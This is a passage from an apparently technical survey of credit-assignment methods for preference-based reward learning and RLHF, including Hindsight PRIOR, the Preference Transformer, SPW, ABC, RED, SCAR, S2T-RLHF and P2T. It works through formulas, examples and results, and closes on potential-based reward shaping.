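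2. To predict the state at the end of a segment, the transformer combines information from the earlier states and actions according to its attention weights, which add up to 1. The importance αₜ of step t is the weight on its state plus the weight on its action, averaged over the layers of the network.
3. The reward model computes its current reward rₜ for every step, and these add up to the predicted return G.
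4. Each step gets a target reward of αₜG, its share of the predicted return.
5. The loss pulls the rewards towards their targets:

L = L_pref + λ × average of (rₜ − αₜG)².

Suppose a segment has four steps and the reward model currently gives each a reward of 1, so G is 4. The last column shows how far and in which direction training pushes each reward, calculated as the negative derivative of the average squared error with the targets held fixed.

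| Step | Importance | Current reward | Target | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards the cup | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Reach | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Grip | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Lift | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The pulls add up to zero, so the term moves reward between steps without changing the total. If the labels fix the return at 4 but don't otherwise constrain the rewards, the rewards settle at (0.4, 0.8, 2, 0.8) however small λ is. With equal importances, every target would be G/T and the added term would be the variance of the rewards, which Ren and colleagues penalise. The attention weights therefore distinguish Hindsight PRIOR from a preference for even rewards.

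One weakness of the formula is that importances are never negative, so in a segment with a positive return every step has a target of zero or more, even if the step was a mistake. Suppose the arm drops the cup at the third step and then recovers well enough for the return to stay at 4. If the drop has an importance of 0.5, the added term pulls its reward towards +2. The preference loss can correct this when drops occur mostly in rejected segments, but the added term opposes that correction.

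The pull also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which comparisons of equally long segments do not determine. Subtracting 1 from all four rewards in the example makes the return 0, so all the targets become 0 and the pull disappears, even though gripping is as important as before.

*Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) used an earlier version of this method. It turned the rewards into shares that add up to 1, exp(rₜ)/Σ exp(r), and penalised the KL divergence between the importances and these shares. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two match. For the importances in the example, they match when the rewards are (0, 0.69, 1.61, 0.69) or these numbers plus any constant, so the position of zero no longer matters. However, this penalty favours giving the most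 important steps the highest rewards even in a segment that people rejected. The later squared-error version reverses the order when the return is negative, so that the most important step gets the most negative reward.

The 2022 version had a second added term, based on a model that looked at both segments and predicted the label. The term was meant to give more of the reward to steps that influenced this prediction more. In a preliminary test on an 8-by-8 grid, where a program supplied the labels, the combined method learned a suitable reward from 40 comparisons, while PEBBLE, an existing method designed to use fewer labels, needed 96.

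### Results for Hindsight PRIOR

In their main tests, Verma and Metcalf added their term to PEBBLE and compared it with PEBBLE alone and with three other extensions of PEBBLE. SURF reduces the number of labels needed by predicting some of them, RUNE directs the agent to explore where the reward model is uncertain, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent is learning. They used six robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and three locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), with five random seeds each. A program provided the labels by always choosing the segment with the higher hand-written reward.

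| Method | MetaWorld | DMC |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight PRIOR | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| PEBBLE | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| SURF | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| RUNE | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| MRN | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A score of 1 would mean that an agent did as well as one trained on the hand-written reward. The scores are success rates on MetaWorld and returns on DMC, averaged over training, so they reflect both how fast an agent learned and how well it eventually performed. The learning curves show these separately. On a door-opening task, agents reached a 100% success rate after about 350,000 steps with Hindsight PRIOR, compared with about 550,000 with the other methods. On a window-opening task, the final success rate was 100% with Hindsight PRIOR and 80% with the other methods.

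Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score on all six MetaWorld tasks, though it led by only 0.69 to 0.67 on button pressing. But on DMC, SURF was ahead on the walking task for a two-legged robot, by 0.66 to 0.60, and PEBBLE was marginally ahead on the one for a four-legged robot. Most of the gain over PEBBLE came from two of the three DMC tasks.

Verma and Metcalf also made the labelling program give some wrong answers on the window-opening task. With 20% of the labels wrong, Hindsight PRIOR still did better than PEBBLE did with none wrong. A regulariser would ideally have this effect, since a term that doesn't depend on the labels can limit the damage from bad ones, but they tested it on only one task.

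Further experiments tested possible sources of the gain. When every step had the same importance, the method performed as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, so spreading the return evenly explains little of the improvement. Teaching the reward network about the environment's dynamics without dividing the return among steps also brought only a marginal gain. The attention weights therefore seem to contribute to the improvement.

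The importances may not need to differ much from step to step. Verma and Metcalf tried to sharpen them by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 and then applying the softmax function, and the results hardly changed. But this formula cannot make one step more than about 2.7 times as important as another. For example, it turns (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2) into (0.16, 0.20, 0.43, 0.20), where the values are closer together. The experiment is therefore evidence that mild differences are enough, but weaker evidence that sharper ones wouldn't help.

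Agents learned nothing when λ was so large that the added term dominated. This is because the term does not depend on which segment the judge preferred, and it is zero whenever the rewards are proportional to the importances, including when every reward is zero. Importance can help distribute reward within a segment, but the labels are still needed to determine whether the segment was good.

### Weights inside the preference model

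Hindsight PRIOR still predicts choices from a plain sum of rewards, in which every step counts equally. If people judge by a few striking moments, that prediction is itself wrong. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, therefore changed the preference model instead of adding a term to the loss. The probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B becomes

P(A ≻ B) = σ(Σₜ wₜ(A) rₜ(A) − Σₜ wₜ(B) rₜ(B)),

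where the weights within each segment are positive and add up to 1. A single transformer produces both the rewards and the weights. The reward at a step can depend on everything that has happened up to then, such as how many times a robot has already turned over. The weight can depend on the whole segment. Both come from the preference labels alone, through the usual cross-entropy loss.

The weights change how much a label affects each step's reward. If the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.88 in the earlier four-step example, the derivative of the plain loss with respect to each step's reward is −0.12. Under the weighted sum, with weights of (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2), the derivatives are −0.012, −0.024, −0.06 and −0.024, so the reward for gripping changes five times as fast as the reward for moving towards the cup. The reward of a step with a very small weight hardly changes,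 whereas Hindsight PRIOR pulls such a reward towards zero.

Learned weights don't remove the ambiguity in the labels. Each label is a single bit that constrains only the difference between the two trajectories' weighted sums of rewards. The network fits both the rewards and the weights to that bit, so it can raise a sum either by raising the reward of a heavily weighted step or by moving weight to a step whose reward is already high.

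The agent is also trained on the rewards without the weights, which can reverse the predicted preference. Suppose segment A has rewards of (0, 0, 4, 0) and the weights above, while segment B has a reward of 1.5 and a weight of 0.25 at every step. The weighted sums are 2 for A and 1.5 for B, so the model predicts that people prefer A. But the unweighted sums are 4 and 6, so the agent receives more reward for behaving as in B.

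The method still worked well in tests with human labels. Kim and colleagues made 100 to 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves and trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behaviour. The table shows average scores over eight runs. The first two columns of results use equal weights, and in the second the reward can depend on the past.

| Tasks | Single-step reward | Reward with memory | Preference Transformer | True reward |
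|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Locomotion | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The Preference Transformer had the best learned reward on nine of the 12 datasets, and its advantage was largest in the mazes. Memory alone doesn't explain the maze result, because the model with memory but equal weights did worse there. That model is an LSTM, an older kind of network, so the gap could come from the transformer architecture as well as from the weights.

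Kim and colleagues also plotted the weights and rewards for one successful and one failed maze segment. The rewards rose as the robot approached the goal and stayed low while it struggled in a corner. The weights instead rose sharply when the robot turned right towards the goal and when it flipped over. A person could plausibly notice these moments, but two segments are too few to show how often the weights rise at them.

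### Weights from a demonstration

The Preference Transformer did much worse in later tests by Gao, Shi and colleagues (*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). With 100 labels, it was less successful than the plain preference loss on seven of eight MetaWorld tasks. Gao and colleagues suspect that the transformer is too complex for the amount of data, which fits the concern that the labels have to determine both rewards and weights.

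Their own method, search-based preference weighting (SPW), keeps the weighted sum but takes the weights from an expert's demonstration of the task. For each step in a segment, it finds the most similar state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance dₜ between them. The weight is

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ),

where a small τ concentrates the weight on the closest step and a very large one makes all weights equal. If the four steps with the cup have distances of 2, 1, 0.3 and 1, then τ = 0.7 gives weights of 0.05, 0.20, 0.55 and 0.20. This value of τ worked best of the five that Gao and colleagues tried, and equal weights were clearly worse.

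They gave SPW a single demonstration and trained agents on fixed data, with five seeds per task. The table shows the agents' average success rates over the eight tasks. LiRE ranks several segments at a time instead of comparing pairs. The adapted version of D-REX creates extra comparisons by ranking the demonstration above ordinary trajectories.

| Method | Uses a demonstration | 100 labels (%) | 200 labels (%) |
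|---|---|---|---|
| Plain preference loss | no | 45.2 | 42.5 |
| Preference Transformer | no | 34.4 | 39.0 |
| LiRE | no | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| D-REX, adapted | yes | 47.2 | 44.9 |
| SPW | yes | 62.1 | 68.7 |

The comparison with D-REX is the fairest, because both methods had the same demonstration. SPW's lead over D-REX suggests that a demonstration is more useful for showing which steps matter than for generating extra comparisons. The results for single tasks are noisy, with standard deviations often above ten points, and the plain loss did slightly worse with twice as many labels.

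Gao and colleagues also compared the two ways of using importance. They kept the weights from the demonstration but applied them through Hindsight PRIOR's squared-error term instead of the weighted sum. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Task | Labels | Plain loss | Squared-error term | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 100 | 40.4 | 39.2 | 50.0 |
| Sweep | 200 | 23.2 | 36.8 | 74.8 |
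| Handle pull | 100 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 50.4 |
| Handle pull | 200 | 27.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| Dial turn | 100 | 34.0 | 34.4 | 46.4 |
| Dial turn | 200 | 44.0 | 38.4 | 48.4 |

The weighted sum performed best every time, while the squared-error term did about as well as the plain loss at 100 labels. (Elsewhere, Gao and colleagues report 53.2% for the weighted sum on handle pull with 100 labels.) They attribute the difference to a conflict between the preference loss and the added term. That is plausible, since the squared-error term requires rewards to be proportional to the weights, whereas the weighted sum allows a heavily weighted step to have a low or negative reward. The comparison doesn't refute the results of Verma and Metcalf, who took their weights from a world model and trained agents that kept collecting new experience and labels.

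Gao and colleagues' explanation of why the plain loss is not enough is less convincing. In one segment of a box-closing task, the rewards learned with the plain loss were almost flat, although the true reward varied. They say that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one has the higher predicted return. But the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns weakens only gradually. Its size is 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.48 when the preferred segment is ahead by 0.1, and 0.12 when it is ahead by 2. A more likely cause is that a few hundred labels cover too few different mixtures of steps for the plain loss to tell the steps apart.

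SPW also did well in a small test with human labels. Experienced annotators supplied 200 labels for each of two tasks. On box closing, the success rate was 56.4% with SPW, 19.2% with the Preference Transformer and 2.0% with D-REX. On sweeping an object into a hole, the rates were 70.0%, 39.2% and 40.4%, respectively.

Similarity to an expert is a poor measure of how much a mistake matters, though. A good demonstration contains no dropped cups, so a drop is unlike any step in it and gets a low weight. If a person rejects a segment because of the drop, SPW mainly lowers the reward for the steps that most resemble the expert's. Their reward recovers only if they also appear in enough preferred segments.

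### Whether predictive steps are the ones people judge

Hindsight PRIOR needs no demonstration, but it makes the bolder assumption that people base their choices on the same steps that help a world model predict the future. Verma and Metcalf argue that people pay selective attention when they evaluate behaviour, looking for the moments that sum up what happened. Such moments should also help to predict how a segment ends. In one example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which involved a jump from a platform to a rope, the world model put weight on the point of launch. A human viewer might also pick that moment as decisive.

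The link between prediction and attention weights is weaker than this example suggests. In the robot tasks, the state includes the information the simulator uses to compute what happens next, so the latest state and action are enough to predict the next state. A perfect world model could therefore ignore everything earlier, which would give the last step an importance of 1 and pull the whole return onto it. The trained models do put weight on earlier steps, but accurate prediction doesn't require that weight to fall on the decisive ones.

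The main experiments can't test the part of the assumption that concerns humans, because no human took part. The labelling program sums the hand-written reward over all the steps, with equal weight on each. The gain must have come from some match between the world model's attention and the places where the hand-written reward was high or low, or from some other benefit of uneven targets. Shuffling the importances among the steps of each segment would distinguish these explanations. If agents learned just as fast with shuffled importances, the gain would not be due to which steps had high importance.

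Programs are also imperfect substitutes for people. Kim and colleagues compared their own choices with those of a program that used the true reward, and found high rates of disagreement across their tasks. In the maze, people considered the direction the robot was heading, which the program ignored. On some easy tasks, models that weight every step equally did better with the program's labels than with human ones, as expected if the program weights steps equally and people don't. The Preference Transformer did well with both. This supports the claim that people don't simply add up a reward over the steps, but not the claim that a world model can find the steps they care about.

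A world model is also trained without the preference labels, so the importances it provides can't adapt to the person giving them. Suppose one person wants the arm to lift the cup quickly and another wants it to avoid spilling. If they watch the same segments, Hindsight PRIOR assigns the same importances for both, although the first person may be judging the approach and the second the lift. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important, and leave a comparison with human attention to future work. ABC takes the attention weights from the reward model itself, so the labels have at least some influence over which steps count.

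## The view that the score can be divided after the reward model is trained

A developer who already has a good reward model may not want to retrain it with an extra loss term. The term needs a weight, and Nikulkov's experiments with TCRM showed that too large a weight damages the final score. The developer can instead leave the reward model unchanged and divide its final score among the tokens while the language model trains. Attention Based Credit (ABC) divides the score using attention weights that the reward model already computes when it scores the response. Other methods measure how the score changes when part of the response is missing or replaced.

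### Dividing by attention

ABC comes from Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A transformer reward model computes its score from its representation of the last token. The last attention layer builds this representation from a weighted average of information about all the tokens, and ABC uses the weights as a measure of importance. It averages them over the parallel parts of the layer, called heads, and rescales them so that the weights αₜ on the response's tokens add up to 1. If the final score is R, token t receives

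rₜ = βαₜR,

and the last token receives a further (1 − β)R. The constant β lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the score to spread. The total is R whatever its value. Since the model computes the weights while scoring the response, ABC needs almost no extra computation.

Suppose the answer "Sydney, no, it's Canberra" has a final score of 0.8 and attention weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. When β is 1, the four tokens receive 0.24, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.32. "Sydney" receives a positive reward although it is wrong, because attention weights are never negative. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that a response with both good and bad parts will have a score near zero, so the misplaced rewards will be small.

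This reply depends on where the scores' zero point is set, a weakness ABC shares with Hindsight PRIOR. If every score were 1 lower, this answer would score −0.2 and ABC would penalise all four tokens, with the largest penalty on "Canberra" because it has the most attention.

Chan and colleagues compared ABC with PPO on the final score alone and with dividing the score evenly. The table shows the average reward during training, which reflects both how fast the language model learned and how well it performed by the end.

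| Task | Language model | Final score only | Even division | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | GPT-J, 6B | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7B | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC reached ordinary PPO's highest reward in fewer than half as many steps. The difference on summaries is within the margin of error. In dialogue, dividing the score evenly accounts for 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so attention added little there. An AI judge still preferred the ABC model's answers to the ordinary PPO model's 69% of the time.

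The film reviews are therefore the best evidence that attention carries useful information. Chan and colleagues also tried attention weights from the language model that wrote the reviews, and these did only about as well as the final score alone, so the reward model's weights seem to contain more specific information than which words matter in general. But the reward came from a sentiment classifier, not from human comparisons, and a few words often determine the sentiment of a review.

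Spreading the score also made training more stable on long texts. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be 140 to 160 tokens long, training with ordinary PPO often reached a good policy and then lost it. Dividing the score evenly prevented this as well as ABC did. Chan and colleagues didn't tune PPO for each length, so better settings might have prevented some of the failures.

### Crediting changes in the score

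Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the partial scores of an ordinary reward model. The small layer that turns the last token's representation into a score can do the same for every earlier token. Let uₜ be the partial score after token t, and u₀ the score of the prompt alone. Each token receives its increment,

rₜ = uₜ − uₜ₋₁.

The intermediate scores cancel when the increments are summed, so the total for a response of T tokens is u_T − u₀. This differs from the final score only by the prompt's score, u₀, which is the same for every response to that prompt. As with ABC, a developer can mix the increments with the original final reward.

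Suppose the prompt about Australia's capital scores 0.1 and the partial scores after the four words are −0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. Each word's credit is the change from the previous score, so the credits are −0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, and RED penalises the first word, "Sydney". Adding a constant to every score changes none of the credits. Unlike RUDDER and TCRM, which use the same rule, RED applies it to a model trained only to score complete responses.

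RED measures what each token adds to the text before it. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, measure what a piece of text adds to every possible selection of the other pieces. They use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who produced it. Here the players are N pieces of text, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. For any set S of pieces, v(S) is the reward model's score when spaces replace all the other pieces, and v is 0 when no pieces are left. The credit for piece i is

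Σ_S [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of pieces in S and the sum covers every set that excludes i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the pieces in S come before i. The formula therefore adds the pieces one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that piece i makes.

Take a review of three sentences: "The plot is dull" (A), "The acting is superb" (B) and "I loved it" (C). Suppose the reward model gives these scores:

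- A alone −1, B alone 2, C alone 3;
- A and B together 1, A and C together 2, B and C together 4;
- all three 3.

| Order of adding | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| A, C, B | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, C, A | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C, A, B | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| C, B, A | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The credits add up to the final score of 3, and the criticism of the plot gets a negative credit. B and C partly repeat each other, so each adds less to the score when the other is present, and the Shapley value splits this overlap between them. The first row is the reading order. If the prompt scores 0, RED gives exactly the credits in that row, which are −1, 2 and 2.

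Averaging over all orders may not suit reinforcement learning. When the language model writes "I loved it", the sentence about the acting is already there, and the choice adds 2 to the score. The Shapley credit is 2.5 because it also counts orders in which the sentence about the acting comes later. Cao and colleagues justify the rule as fair because it gives equal credit for equal contributions and none to a piece that never changes the score. But credit used in the policy gradient has to measure the effect of a choice given the text so far, which is a different requirement.

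### The cost of Shapley values

Exact Shapley values require a score for every set of pieces. N pieces form 2^N sets, which is 8 for three pieces, about a million for 20, and about nine quadrillion for 53 tokens, the length of the summaries in one of the SCAR experiments. Cao and colleagues therefore arrange the pieces in nested groups and compute Owen values, a variant of Shapley values. To assess a piece, they include or exclude each of the other groups as a whole, so the number of scores grows with N² instead of 2^N.

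Even so, 1,000 training steps with single tokens took 48 GPU hours on a model with 1 billion parameters. Using phrases found by a grammatical parser instead reduced this to 7 hours, and the two versions earned similar rewards in one run each. The phrase version also earned more reward than ABC or ordinary PPO for the same computing time, again in single runs.

### Results for RED and SCAR

Cao and colleagues used five random seeds per task and report average rewards on test prompts after training.

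| Task | Language model | Final score only | Even division | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia, 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA, 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR's learning curves also rose faster than the others on all three tasks. AI judges preferred its summaries to ordinary PPO's 61.2% of the time and its dialogue answers 56.3% of the time.

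The even-division results show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. Chan and colleagues found that even division did worse than the final score alone on film reviews and better in dialogue. Cao and colleagues started from the same code but changed some settings and measured reward after training instead of during it, and they found the reverse on both tasks. Gains of less than a point, such as SCAR's in dialogue, may therefore not carry over to another set-up.

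The evidence on ABC conflicts too. In dialogue, SCAR won 54.9% of its comparisons with ABC and 56.3% of those with ordinary PPO. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ABC would therefore beat ordinary PPO only about 51% of the time, but Chan and colleagues measured 69% in a direct comparison.

Li and colleagues tested RED and ABC on larger models. The next table shows the average reward after training and the trained model's win rate minus its loss rate against the starting model, in percentage points, with GPT-4 as the judge.

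| Task | Starting model | Reward, PPO | Reward, ABC | Reward, RED | GPT-4 margin, PPO | GPT-4 margin, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Llama, 7B | 1.46 | −0.43 | 3.48 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions | Llama 3, 8B | 3.97 | 2.48 | 5.63 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.16 | not reported | 4.50 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries | Llama, 7B | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries | Llama 3, 8B | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.99 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
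| Summaries | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.62 | not reported | 1.67 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

RED had the highest reward every time, though its lead on summaries with the first Llama model was only 0.004. In GPT-4's judgments, RED's margin was much larger than PPO's in three rows and about the same in the other three. ABC earned less reward than ordinary PPO in all four tests, and Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't capture what the score depends on. These results were measured after training, so they don't show how much faster RED learned.

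On a task with separate scores for helpfulness and harm, RED divided each score in the same way. It improved both in three of five comparisons. In one of the other two, which used an algorithm without a critic, answers became more helpful but the share of safe ones fell from 44% to 37%. If the two scores conflict, optimising them harder can make one of them worse.

### Sentences before tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that assigning credit to single tokens can be too fine-grained. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and they give one noisy verdict on the whole response. Dividing that verdict among hundreds of tokens may add detail it never contained and amplify the reward model's errors. *S2T-RLHF* therefore divides the score among sentences first.

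1. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the score R and the sentence's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) change.
2. A regression on these changes produces an influence vector vᵢ for each sentence, which points in the direction of meaning that raises the score most.
3. A rule based on Nash bargaining, a theory of how people might fairly divide a gain, turns these vectors into positive utilities uᵢ. Sentence i receives uᵢ/Σu × R.
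4. A small network gives each token in the sentence a positive weight. The weights add up to 1 and divide the sentence's reward.

The bargaining rule finds positive coefficients βᵢ such that uᵢβᵢ = 1, where uᵢ = Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)βⱼ. If the influence vectors are at right angles, uᵢ is the length of vᵢ. Two sentences whose vectors have lengths 2 and 1 then receive two thirds and one third of the score. As in ABC, all the shares have the same sign, so a false sentence in a good response still receives a reward.

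There are no labels for the token weights, so the small network that produces them trains together with the language model and minimises the same loss, −A log π, where A is a token's advantage and π its probability. As written, this loss falls when a positive advantage moves to tokens that already have a high probability under the language model, whether or not they were decisive. Chen and colleagues limit how far the weights can change the advantages, which also limits this effect.

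They trained Gemma-2, with 9 billion parameters, on dialogue about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| S2T-RLHF compared with | Won (%) | Lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 53 | 37 |
| ABC | 52 | 38 |
| SCAR | 48 | 43 |
| Sentence division only | 55 | 35 |
| Token weights only | 49 | 42 |

The last two rows fit the argument for sentences less well. The full method beat the sentence-only version by a larger margin than it beat the token-only version, which also ended training with a higher reward than the sentence-only version. The case for sentences rests on stability, because under aggressive training settings the token-only version was more likely to become unstable early on, while the sentence-only version stayed comparatively steady. This agrees with the results of Yin and colleagues on Phi3-mini, where rewards for longer pieces of text did better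 than rewards for single tokens. The extra stability requires more computation, because the reward model has to score several altered versions of every response.

### Dividing the score of a reasoning step

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, start with a finer signal. Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), divides the scores that a process reward model gives to each step of a solution. The influence Iᵢ of a token is the drop in the step's score R_s when a padding token, which carries almost no meaning, replaces it. Testing every token separately would be slow, so they estimate all the influences at once from the gradient:

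Iᵢ ≈ ∇R_s · (eᵢ − e_pad),

where eᵢ and e_pad are the embeddings of the token and the padding, and the gradient is with respect to eᵢ. The estimate takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, and would be exact if the score changed linearly between the two embeddings. Token i then receives

R_s + ηwᵢR_s, where wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|.

If a step of three tokens scores 0.6 and the influences are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With η at 0.5, the rewards are 0.78, 0.66 and 0.66, which add up to 2.1. P2T doesn't preserve the total because it gives every token the step's whole score and then adds a share based on the token's weight.

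Wu and colleagues added these rewards to GRPO's advantages, which were otherwise based only on whether the final answer was correct. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 53.8%. Three smaller language models gained between 2.5 and 9.4 points. On AIME25, a competition with 30 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO in a quarter to a third of the steps.

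These comparisons give P2T information that ordinary GRPO lacks, since the process reward model has learned which steps are correct. Wu and colleagues separated the two effects on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Giving each token its step's score raised the average from 48.0% to 50.6%, and dividing the score according to each token's influence raised it to 53.8%. In a step of 50 tokens the weights average 0.02, so the division increases the average token's reward by only 1%. It is hard to see how such a small change could add 3.2 points unless a few tokens have most of the influence. The published averages also have no error bars.

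### Compared with changing the training loss

Dividing the score afterwards works with reward models whose training data is private. The reward model's accuracy on complete responses can't fall, because its weights don't change. A developer can also try another rule for dividing the score without retraining the model. ABC, SCAR and S2T-RLHF preserve the total exactly, and RED preserves it up to a constant for each prompt, so complete responses keep their ranking. However, ABC requires the reward model and the language model to split text into the same tokens.

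These methods are weak because they assign credit using signals that the reward model wasn't trained to make meaningful. Comparisons train the final score but not the attention weights behind it, which ABC uses, and in Nikulkov's tests ABC found errors in solutions much less reliably than TCRM did. RED relies on scores for partial responses, which were close to chance at the halfway point for most of the models Nikulkov trained in the standard way. SCAR assumes that the reward model gives sensible scores to text full of gaps, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation. Ideally, they would have the language model fill the gaps and average the resulting scores, but this would take far more computation.

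RED's good results are puzzling if partial scores are so poor. Part of the explanation may be how PPO uses them. With γ and λ both at 1, a token's estimated advantage is the sum of its own and all later rewards minus the critic's prediction. Under RED this is

u_T − uₜ₋₁ − V(sₜ),

so the partial score acts as a second prediction alongside the critic's. If it is good, the critic has less to learn. If it is bad, the critic can learn to cancel it, because both depend only on the text so far. Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model did great damage when it scored pieces of text directly, without this cancellation.

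To answer the objection that the credit is inaccurate, Li and colleagues added random noise to every token's reward, with the same standard deviation as the rewards in that response, and corrected the last reward to keep the total unchanged. RED still did better than ordinary PPO. Unlike random noise, however, an error that always favours the same kind of token does not average out over many responses. ABC did poorly in their tests, which suggests that systematic errors can do harm even when the total is right.

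### Whether attribution measures contribution

A token's contribution to an outcome depends on what would have happened without it. Zhang defines this contribution by comparing two continuations from the same point, one after the token the model wrote and one after an alternative. The token's effect is the average difference in final reward, which depends on the alternative chosen and on how the model continues. Attention weights and deletion scores instead measure how one reward model responds to a finished text. Zhang treats reward models and critics as proxies unless someone has checked them against real continuations.

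The difference matters most for early tokens. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the answer begins "Yes" and then repeats the claim in full. Deleting "Yes" from the finished answer would hardly change its meaning, so SCAR and P2T may give it little credit. But if the model had begun with "No", the rest of the answer would probably have been wrong. RED can credit "Yes" as soon as it appears, but only if the partial score after one word is informative.

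Attention has further problems as a measure. In an example from Cao and colleagues, ABC gave much of the credit for a film review to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. For the same review, SCAR gave "powerful" 2.2 and "moving" 4.0. Cao and colleagues point out that much of the processing happens in earlier layers. By the last layer, the representation of a full stop can contain information about the whole sentence, so a high weight on it doesn't mean the punctuation mattered.

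P2T's tests give mixed evidence. Replacing tokens with an end-of-turn marker instead of padding reduced the average from 53.8% to 50.3%, slightly below the result with no division, so the quality of the influence estimates seems to matter. But P2T ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score, so a harmful token in a good step receives extra reward. A version that took the sign into account reached only 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative influences within a step don't balance, but using the sign should have helped if the influences measured contribution well.

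They handle noisy estimates by giving every token the full score of its step, which limits how much errors in the influences can change the token's reward. This makes training safer, but it also lets the method work without locating credit accurately. A direct check would be to replace a sample of tokens, let the language model finish each response several times, and compare the change in average score with the credit each method assigned. The main experiments for these five methods instead test the credit indirectly, by measuring how well the language model performs after training.

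## Does spreading the reward change which behaviour is best?

An agent can learn the right behaviour even when credit goes to the wrong steps. It tries to maximise its return, so its best policy depends on how the returns of whole trajectories compare. Some ways of spreading reward provably leave that comparison unchanged, but the penalties that researchers add to a reward model's loss aren't guaranteed to.

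### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means giving an agent extra reward on top of its usual one, and it can backfire. In an experiment that Randløv and Alstrøm published in 1998, an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in a loop instead, because it could collect the extra reward again on every lap. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of extra reward that rules this out. They give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

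γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for a step from s to s′. The function Φ can be anything, including a bad guess about which states are promising.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the proof. Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the trajectory ends in a terminal state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. If it never ends, γ^T shrinks to zero and the result is the same, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The starting state s₀ doesn't depend on anything the agent does, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and their order stays the same.

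In the robot arm example, suppose lifting the cup earns a reward of 3 and every other step earns nothing. Let γ be 1, and let the potential be 0 away from the cup, 1 at the cup, 2 with the cup gripped and 0 once the arm has lifted it, which ends the episode. With shaping, reaching the cup earns 1 − 0 = 1, gripping it earns 2 − 1 = 1 and lifting it earns 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, so the rewards change from (0, 0, 3) to (1, 1, 1). Withdrawing from the cup earns −1, so the arm gains nothing by reaching for it repeatedly.

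Conversely, any extra reward that preserves the best policies in every possible environment must have this form, apart from a rescaling of the reward. In a particular environment, other changes to the reward can also leave the best policies unchanged.

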